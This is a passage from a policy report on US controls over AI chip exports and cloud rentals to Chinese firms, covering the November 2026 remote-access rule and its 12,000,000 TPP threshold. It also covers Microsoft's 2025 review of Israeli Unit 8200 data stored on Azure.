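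In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements of a broader chip rule from the end of the Biden administration. Some exporters may have thought that the restriction on companies with Chinese headquarters had lapsed too, but on 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it still applied. A company needs a licence if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China, even if the chips are going to Singapore or Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* advises exporters to establish who owns a buyer before shipping and to review past sales.

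This KYC check will find a Chinese parent that appears in company records, but a buyer with a Singaporean owner on paper may pass. A November 2026 rule relies less on company records because it requires a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, whoever the buyer is.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would give the exporter some information about where its chips are after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, statements from the companies and signals from the chips.

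One way to use such signals relies on the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the answer arrives within 2 milliseconds, the message can't have travelled more than 300 kilometres each way. A chip that replies this quickly to a computer in Singapore can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because even light would need 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because either distance or ordinary network delays could explain it.

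The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. The company now has a system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the senators helps detect smuggling, so some form of location check seems practical.

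False alarms may be a bigger problem than the physics. If 2% of a million chips are out of contact on a given day because of repairs or network faults (an invented figure), the system will report 20,000 missing chips, most of which are where they should be. Investigators would do better to look for whole groups of chips that stay out of contact for months, and then visit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest company time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. Nvidia's inspectors at Megaspeed knew which boxes they were not being shown, but with enough warning those boxes might have been moved before the inspectors arrived.

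Even a perfect location check would not reveal what a chip is doing. If Tencent used a licensed H200 in Shenzhen for military research, the check would show only that the chip is in Shenzhen. Location checks are therefore useful for limiting the number of chips in China, because they make the count more accurate, but they would do almost nothing to test the certifications about military use.

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and by July lawmakers were trying to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill; China denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that chip exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary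 Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), although Congress had not yet released the final text the next day. McGuire expects all three to pass by the end of the year. If the act passes in the form the House committee approved, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, and it could choose periodic inspections instead of signals from the chips.

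## Renting AI chips through the cloud

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them. A company in Shanghai could log in to a data centre in another country, send its code and data, and get back a trained model. The chips never entered China, so even a perfect location check would have shown them where the exporter said they were.

American law allowed this because renting out computing power did not count as an export. BIS took that view in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant sending someone a machine, a program or technical knowledge, and a customer who only used a machine received none of these.

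INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health research, gained the use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in this way. The Wall Street Journal traced the deal in November 2025. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which may also have supplied Megaspeed. Aivres then sold 32 server racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, which needed no shell company or false certification to use them. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with American export rules.

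The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Datasection, a Japanese company, had set aside much of its stock of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan for Tencent, which had arranged the deal through an intermediary.

### Bringing the bank's checks to the cloud

A supplier has more power over chips it rents out than over chips it sells, because it still has them. On this basis, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies check the identity of their largest AI customers as banks do, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. A cloud company can also set how much computing a customer gets and cut it off at any time, which an exporter can't do once a chip has shipped.

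Egan and Heim wanted the duty to apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust as the technology changed. This would exempt most customers, since few rent enough chips to train a leading model. It would also help with the base-rate problem, because a cloud company would have only a short list of very large renters to examine, whereas a bank has to look for launderers among millions of accounts.

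In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, collecting details such as the name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on a January 2021 executive order, which was mainly about hackers who rented American servers under false names, and the reporting requirement on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

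The Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day, which removed the basis for the AI reports. He did not revoke the 2021 order that day, but it directs a department to write a rule, and cloud companies have no duty under it until that rule is final.

Congress has worked separately to close the gap. The Cloud AI Act, a House bill from July 2023, would have barred Americans from helping anyone in China use controlled chips over the cloud. The more flexible Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to an item as well as its export. The House passed a version in September 2024, but it died in the Senate. The House passed another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

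That bill had not become law by November 2026, but Chinese companies were already preparing for it. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story based on three unnamed people. According to the story, a major Chinese cloud company discussed securing capacity overseas, and others contacted data centres about reserving it. The companies feared that the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive would help the bill pass. Four days after the story appeared, BIS announced its own rule.

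### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it aims to treat remote access more like chip shipments, which are already controlled. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) The announcement adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is odd because BIS has to enforce it.

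Under the new rule, BIS regulates the supply of chips that will be rented out, but renting out a chip is still not an export. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if the company has "knowledge" that the chip is for a data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Wiley's lawyers conclude that this narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

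In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Suppose a new data centre in Malaysia orders 5,000 chips and has a single customer, which it won't name. An exporter that ships the chips without asking more questions is taking a serious legal risk. But if the data centre names a plausible customer and produces convincing papers, and nothing else looks wrong, the exporter probably doesn't have "knowledge", even if the papers are forged. The standard is therefore much less effective against buyers who lie convincingly than against wilful ignorance by exporters.

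A lot of computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the chips can be at one data centre or across "linked data centres", which are sites networked so closely that they share work and copy data as a single whole. An operator with several sites therefore has to work out whether they count as one, and the firm suggests considering whether to serve Chinese customers from separate machines.

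The rule applies the same headquarters test to cloud customers that already applied to chip sales. INF Tech is based in Shanghai, so it would clearly fall under it. The rule also covers access that a data centre provides indirectly, so Tencent could not escape it by renting through an intermediary. But a company can move its headquarters. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and many founders have good commercial reasons to do the same. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), directs data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control. This should make a nominal owner less useful than it was to Megaspeed, although the supplier still has to find the real owner.

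The licensing duty continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for Indonesian banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. Unlike the exporter, the data centre deals with its customers every month.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat resembles a card network's threat to a bank. American officials can't directly cut off a customer of a data centre in Jakarta, but they can stop the data centre's owner from buying the next generation of chips.

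Morrison Foerster thinks several of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested. Operators can point out that BIS had said for years that cloud computing was outside its rules. As recently as May 2026, BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they did not have to stop using chips they already had, though Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

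A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Indosat's purchase of those 32 racks would now need a licence even if it had no Chinese customer. The test is crude, because an honest Indonesian hospital will have to wait for a licence too, but it is easy to apply, because an exporter can read the destination on the order. Japan is not on the list, so whether the rule restricts a deal like Tencent's depends on what the supplier knows about the customer.

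The rule also seems to leave a large gap for chips located in the United States. Its summary describes the control as applying to "overseas data centers", and a sale of chips between two American companies in Virginia is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents those chips from Shanghai therefore appears to be outside the rule. The Remote Access Security Act would suit that case better, since it would regulate remote access itself.

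### What fits under 12,000,000 TPP

Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre could rent out at most 757 of them, for a total of 11,984,824, without exceeding the limit. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the maximum is 333. The table applies this calculation to the two known deals, treating their chips as B200s.

| Chips | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H200s | 11.98 million | just under |
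| 333 B200s | about 11.99 million | just under |
| INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips | about 83 million | 7 times |
| Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips | about 540 million | 45 times |

Without a licence, a customer who stays under the limit can still train a model that would have been impressive in 2024, but training a leading model would be very slow. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, which impressed the industry when it came out in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time. An H200 calculates as fast as an H800, so 757 H200s could do the same job in about five months, and INF Tech's cluster could do it in roughly three weeks. But V3 is two years old, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep the 757 chips busy for more than ten years.

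The 758-chip threshold is also far below earlier American thresholds. Biden's 2023 order covered computing clusters in the United States that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H200s. It only required owners to report them, so the comparison is loose. Still, the new threshold will cover many ordinary customers, such as the overseas office of a Chinese carmaker that is training a parking assistant. Officials will consider licences case by case and may approve this one, but they will have to review the application first.

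A customer could try to split a large rental, as a money launderer splits cash deposits. INF Tech's 32 racks would fit under the limit at eight unconnected sites with four racks each. If eight different companies owned the sites, none of them would see the whole order. The rule seems to have been written with this in mind, because the limit applies again if the sites are linked to work as one. A customer who leaves them unlinked loses much of the benefit of a large rental when training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Splitting is much less of a problem for running a finished model for many users, since each site can handle its own share of the requests, or for running hundreds of small experiments. The limit is therefore a better proxy for the ability to train one very large model than for most other things a Chinese company might do with rented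 chips.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" depends on what the chips compute, unlike the parts of the rule described so far, which depend on who the customer is and how much it rents. Recommender systems choose which products a shop displays or which video comes next. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that such systems, like those of online retailers and social media companies, "do not pose the same national security threat".

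There is an obvious case for the exemption. Chinese shopping and video companies have customers worldwide and need chips near them to respond quickly. US officials are not very worried about uses such as product recommendations, but without the exemption they would spend much of their time on licences for them.

But the data centre's operator may know no more than the exporter about what the chips compute. Checking who owns the customer doesn't help, because the companies with the best claim to the exemption are large Chinese internet companies with real recommender systems, and several of them also develop leading language models. Breivik had to invent a farm as cover, but a company with a real shopping app would already have a good reason to rent 20,000 chips and could secretly use 5,000 of them for something else. It could also run recommendations in the daytime and train a language model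 at night, when fewer people are shopping.

The technical difference between the two kinds of program is also shrinking. Older recommender systems relied on huge tables of users and products, which strained a chip's memory more than its arithmetic. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta treated a user's clicks and views as a sequence and trained a model to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Their largest system had 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The quality of its recommendations kept improving as they added computing power, up to about the amount used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A rule that exempts recommenders because they use modest computing power, and use it differently, would be out of date. Exempting them because of what the finished system is for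 makes more sense, but a system's purpose is even harder to see from outside.

### What a cloud company sees and chooses not to see

A cloud company knows who signed the contract, who pays, which chips the customer has and for how many hours. It can also measure how much electricity the machines draw and how much data moves between them and to the outside world. It needs most of this information to bill the customer and keep the building from overheating, and it can collect all of it without opening the customer's files.

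Much of what else a cloud company can see depends on choices and contracts. If a customer rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the company's hardware, the company could technically read its memory. It promises not to, because a drug company or a bank would not put its secrets on a machine whose owner might look at them. When Microsoft reviewed an Israeli military customer in 2025, it used its own business records instead of customer files. Other customers rent whole physical machines and install all the software themselves, so the company can observe little more than power use and network traffic.

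With some newer chips, cloud companies can't look at a customer's work even if they want to. Since the H100, Nvidia has offered confidential computing, in which the chip and the server's processor encrypt the work so that even the data center's owner can't read it. This is very good for privacy, but it means that a government can't solve the problem just by ordering cloud companies to look.

So a supplier that wants to check a claim about recommenders has to rely on what it can observe from outside. In the model at the start of the report, this means finding out how much the meter readings and traffic (*x*) reveal about the program (*z*).

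### Guessing the work from the meter

Training a large model produces a distinctive pattern of power use and data traffic. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, then calculate again. They use much more power while calculating, so the whole building's electricity use rises and falls with each step. Traffic among the chips is heavy, but little data enters or leaves. Running a finished model for the public looks different, because requests arrive from outside at irregular moments and their number usually follows the users' daily routine. Pratyush Patel and colleagues, who studied Microsoft's clusters in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), found much larger coordinated power swings in training than in answering users.

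Software can make finer distinctions than that. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (2022), Matthew Weiss and colleagues trained classifiers to identify what kind of neural network a computing job was training, such as one for images, language or chemistry. They used labeled records from the MIT SuperCloud, a university supercomputer, with readings such as how busy each chip was and how much memory it used, and shortened these to summaries of equal length. The best classifiers were right more than 95% of the time, without any access to the jobs' code or data.

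That result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The jobs were small, the classifier had seen many labelled examples of every kind, and no one at MIT was trying to disguise a language model as something else. The test also did not cover whether a very large job is a modern recommender or a language model, which is the question that matters for the exemption. Some recommenders are now built in nearly the same way as language models, so accuracy on that question could be much lower.

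Suppose the test is 95% accurate anyway, and a supplier runs it on 1,000 jobs whose owners claim the exemption, 20 of them falsely. The test catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 honest jobs, so about 28% of its alarms are correct. That share is far higher than for most of the alarms in earlier sections. The supplier could reasonably call the 68 flagged customers to ask for an explanation, but it shouldn't cut them off.

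Customers who know about the test can change the trace by adding useless calculations during the pauses, varying the timing or mixing two jobs on the same chips. This wastes expensive chip time, so even a test that someone can fool may make cheating less worthwhile. Honest engineers are changing the trace too. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Esha Choukse and colleagues, warns that the power swings of very large training runs could damage the electricity grid. It recommends smoothing them with batteries, chip features and software that fills the pauses with extra work, so a smooth power reading may soon be a sign of good engineering as well as of cheating.

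### Proving what a chip did without showing the program

Alternatively, the customer could prove what it ran. Confidential computing already includes a step called attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key from the factory. The statement can show that the chip is genuine and runs approved basic software. The same method can cover the customer's program by including its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. An auditor could read a recommender system once, under a promise of secrecy, and record its fingerprint. The cloud company would then only have to check that the fingerprints match.

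A matching fingerprint shows that the approved program is running. But many programs are general tools, and their settings and data determine which model they train. The auditor would have to approve the settings and data too, so a company that updates its recommendation system every week would need a new approval every week.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect training after the fact. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep full records of its training runs, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later pick some chips at random, read the stored fingerprints and ask the developer which run produced them. To check the answer, they would repeat a short piece of that run on trusted machines and see whether it gave the same result. The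 developer's secrets could stay on those machines.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a hidden job used 5% of the chips in a data centre, a sample of 60 would miss it only about 5% of the time. The scheme needs software on the chips that records the fingerprints and that the owner can't remove, so Nvidia and its competitors would have to cooperate.

A purely mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing what went into it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents one for AI training. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of a network with 10 million parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters,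 so the method would have to become much faster before anyone could use it on a rented cluster.

Attestation by the chip is practical today, but its security depends on keeping the factory keys secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read data passing between a server's processor and its memory, extracted the signing keys and forged attestations, including ones that Nvidia's system accepted. An attacker has to open the server, which the data centre's owner can do but a customer in Shanghai can't. In the Megaspeed case, officials came to suspect the data-centre company. BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its blacklist in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

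### Blocking customers or watching them

The main argument for controlling rentals is consistency. If it is dangerous for a Chinese company to train a model on chips in Shenzhen, it is no safer for the company to train the same model on rented chips in Jakarta and receive the result over the internet. Controlling shipments but not rentals also hurts American suppliers and achieves little, since the Chinese customer can still train its model on rented chips.

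In early December 2026, Rhodium Group, a research firm, compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It estimated that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, combined with reversing the H200 licences, would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. The estimate combines all three measures, so it doesn't show how much of the change would come from rentals. By 2030 the lead could be anywhere from 5 to 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself.

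People disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth because they expect different things from AI research. Supporters of strict controls, among whom Rhodium counts Anthropic, expect AI systems that build their own successors to give the first country to have them a decisive advantage, perhaps within months. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Others, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, see such systems as one more step in ordinary progress. They think tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner, and the United States would lose the influence it has as a supplier. If they are right about the pace of progress, keeping China dependent for a few more years is worth more than a temporary lead.

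Privacy is a reason for caution even for people who favour controls. The 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies collect personal details about every foreign customer, even someone renting a small server for a photography website. The November rule covers far fewer people because it starts at 12,000,000 TPP. But enforcing the recommender exemption could reverse some of that privacy gain, because an official who doubts a customer's claim will want to see the program. European companies already worry about American access to data on American clouds, and they will worry more if suppliers start inspecting customers' work for the US government.

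The argument for leaving rentals open that most deserves security officials' attention is that rentals can show them what Chinese developers are doing. As long as those developers rent from American companies or their close partners, somebody outside China knows how many chips each developer uses and when a large training run starts. If Washington blocks them, they will move what they can to chips inside China, where no American supplier can measure their use. A government that cuts people off gives them a reason to leave the place where it could watch them, which is the conflict between the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described.

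How much the American government has learned from rentals is not public. Indosat had no duty to tell American officials about INF Tech, and newspaper reporters brought the deal to light. Monitoring rentals is of little use unless suppliers keep good records and pass on the important ones, as Egan and Heim proposed. In Rhodium's other scenario, which comes close to this, the Trump administration would channel Chinese rentals through the large American cloud companies, which are easier to supervise than a new data centre in Johor. The American lead would then peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030, so the US would give up a considerable part of its lead in exchange for better oversight. Rhodium thinks that either policy would first have to close off smuggling and unregulated rentals, and that the most likely result is an inconsistent mix of the two.

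Unlike the H200 sales that the administration approved, rentals let the supplier cut off a customer that breaks its promises. A supplier can lock Tencent out of a rented chip in Osaka the same day, but nobody can lock it out of a chip it has bought and keeps in Shenzhen. It would make sense to be stricter about sales than about rentals of the same chip, but officials currently decide on both case by case.

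China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Much will depend on how officials handle the applications that arrive before 17 February. They could refuse nearly all of them, or approve many on condition that the data centre reports each Chinese customer's chip hours monthly and cuts off any that exceed their allowance.

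## Microsoft and the surveillance data stored on its cloud

In 2025 Microsoft had to judge, without opening a cloud customer's files, whether the customer was breaking Microsoft's rules. It knew the customer was the Israel Ministry of Defense. The dispute was about what Unit 8200, an intelligence agency within the Israeli military, stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

### Two reviews in one year

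A group of Microsoft employees had been campaigning against the company's Israeli contracts since 2024, and early in 2025 news reports described the Israeli military's use of its products during the war in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 May, confirming that it sold Israel's Ministry of Defense software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, with help from an outside firm, and had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no breach of its terms of service.

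Microsoft admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. It did not mention the more important gap, as it turned out, which was that it did not read the files it held on Azure.

On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published a joint investigation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200 moved recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure. Azure let the unit keep the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects its own servers had room for. Sources described a goal of storing "a million calls an hour". Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the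 archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data.

Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, because the report had made "additional and precise allegations". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). The company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial.

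### What the records could confirm

Smith wrote that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's content and that the reviewers had used the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He didn't explain which record supported which finding, but the table shows what each kind could plausibly reveal.

| Question | Where Microsoft could look |
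|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Contracts and account records |
| What does it buy? | Invoices and lists of subscriptions |
| How much does it store, and in which country? | The usage data behind the bills |
| What did Microsoft's engineers build for it? | Internal documents, emails and messages |
| What are the stored files? | The customer's content, which Microsoft did not open |

Microsoft could answer the first three questions with almost no effort. It could apparently also tell parts of the military apart, since Smith wrote that the disabled services had gone to a single unit within the ministry.

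But the breach depended on the last row. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but they don't forbid a defence ministry from renting storage. A know-your-customer (KYC) check would have confirmed the ministry's identity without revealing the breach.

The amount of data could at most suggest that it came from surveillance. According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes stored in the Netherlands by July 2025, which the reporters equated to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The same space could hold drone video or copies of office computers. Dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the reporters couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

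Microsoft therefore acted on its own records and other people's account of the files. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services properly. This was a sensible way to seek the missing information without opening the files, since the ministry could choose what to reveal. The summary mentions no evidence from the ministry that changed the decision.

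### What the reporters added

Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft had the customer's name and account, but people outside the company knew what the account contained. Before September 11, the information was divided differently, with intelligence agencies holding two names and banks holding the matching accounts.

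The reporting also made the second review much narrower. In May, Microsoft had asked broadly whether anyone was using its products to harm people, while in August it could look for one unit, one kind of data and one country. Much of the evidence was probably in its records all along, because the unit had been working with Microsoft's engineers since early 2022.

Some of the decisive information also came from inside Microsoft. The reporters relied on leaked company documents, and Microsoft employees were among their 11 sources. One document described daily contact between the company and the unit. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had learned that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". In Kraakman's terms, Microsoft was as close to the unit as a chaperone, but its headquarters seems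 to have known little more than a bouncer would.

The inquiry examined whether staff in Israel had told Microsoft's leaders everything they knew, according to sources cited in Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*. If they had held anything back, Microsoft could have learned more from them without accessing customer files.

Journalists are a valuable but uneven source of information for a control point. This investigation needed a leak, many willing sources and three news organisations with a strong interest in the customer. A police force storing similar recordings in a country with no free press might never be investigated. Ynet's opinion piece *Microsoft pulls the plug on Israel—and shoots itself in the foot* accuses Microsoft of a double standard. The charge has some merit even if the decision was right, because a company that waits for outside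 reports will act mostly against the customers that reporters watch.

### Should Microsoft have opened the files?

Inspecting the files would have revealed more. A reviewer who opened a few hundred at random would soon have known whether they were phone calls. The reviewer would have needed longer to establish whether the callers were individual suspects or the general population, but the number of different people in the sample would have been a strong clue.

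Smith objects that customers must be able to trust the service. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is still a good one. Hospitals keep patient records on clouds like Azure, companies keep designs and contracts, and governments keep tax files. If Microsoft opened files whenever somebody made a serious allegation, a rival or a hostile state would have a reason to make one. Courts and governments could also demand whatever the reviewers had read. In this case, the reviewers would have listened to the private calls of Palestinians who had never agreed to be recorded.

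Inspection would also work worst against the customers with the most to hide. A customer can encrypt files before uploading them and keep the key, and few organisations know more about encryption than a signals intelligence agency. Routine inspection could therefore expose the data of many hospitals but few intelligence agencies. Encryption does limit how the customer can use the cloud, since an AI service can't translate a recording that it can't decrypt.

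A narrower right of inspection would avoid much of the harm. Contracts with military and intelligence customers could let an independent auditor examine a sample of files when outside evidence and the cloud company's own records point to the same breach. Hospitals would not be affected. Some agencies would refuse to sign, and the company could consider that when deciding whether to sell to them. Microsoft has not announced anything like this.

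### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 seems to have moved its data during the seven weeks between the August report and the cut-off. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's account that up to 8,000 terabytes were held in the Dutch data centre and hastily moved after the August report. A transfer of that size takes about a week over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment, so the destination remains unconfirmed.

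*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that the cut-off did "no damage" to their capabilities. The Israel Democracy Institute's op-ed *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* claims that the decision had already affected signals intelligence. The officials had a reason to play down the loss, and the op-ed was arguing that Israel depended too much on foreign companies. Neither account indicates that the unit deleted the recordings.

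The decision ended Microsoft's part in storing the calls, which matters to anyone who thinks a company should not take part in mass surveillance. There is much less reason to think it reduced the surveillance. A seller of counterfeit software who lost a bank could spend weeks looking for another, but Unit 8200 could choose from other large cloud companies. One source told +972 Magazine that it would have been considerably cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers than to use Azure.

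### Too little or too much

The employees' group, No Azure for Apartheid, objected that Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of its services to a single unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025). The ministry's other contracts continued, including for cybersecurity work. The group wants Microsoft to end them all.

Human-rights organisations gave Microsoft more credit. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) calls the decision "an important first step". Human Rights Watch, with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, asked Microsoft to re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities and to end any relationship that contributes to abuses. Human Rights Watch accuses those authorities of crimes against humanity and acts of genocide, so it would not accept a review that looked only for stored phone calls.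 A server that runs an army's payroll would pass Microsoft's test, but Human Rights Watch might still object if the payroll kept an abusive operation going.

The Israeli military says it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and follows international law. The Israel Democracy Institute's op-ed describes the programme as a counterterrorism initiative. Unit 8200's former head, Yossi Sariel, wanted to find attackers whom the security services did not already suspect, which an agency can hardly do by recording only its suspects. But that aim also explains why the programme recorded so many people who had done nothing. An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the archive.

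Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford and a former journalist at the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, thinks technology companies may have to restrain surveillance because courts and security agencies often fail to. He also asks where they would stop. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, and not just to storing the recordings, it might also have to worry about an intelligence agency's use of Word or Windows. And if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop using their services, and the companies would then lose their ability to restrain them.

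### What Microsoft changed in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, was stepping down. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that he left after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, and that Microsoft put the Israeli office under its French one. Microsoft's announcement praised his record. No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to cover up its own actions, according to The National (2026). The digital-rights group EFF welcomed the departure as a sign of accountability, but complained that outsiders had to guess how it was connected to the inquiry. It also urged Amazon and Google, which sell services to the same ministry, to follow Microsoft's example.

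The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported that Microsoft closed the inquiry in June. Covington's findings had not changed since September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that nobody had examined the stored data and that the final summary left out the staff departures in Israel.

In the summary, Microsoft promises stricter reviews before national-security contracts, new checks when a conflict or a project changes, and better guidance for employees. Two other measures deal more directly with what went wrong. Employees can now use an internal website to report concerns about how customers use Microsoft's technology, anonymously if they wish. Microsoft is also reviewing how it handles security clearances in some countries. An employee with a clearance may have a legal duty to keep a government's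 secrets, even from managers in the United States, so the website is of limited use if the people who know most are not allowed to report what they know. Microsoft promises not to retaliate against those who report, although it fired several employees over their protests in 2025.

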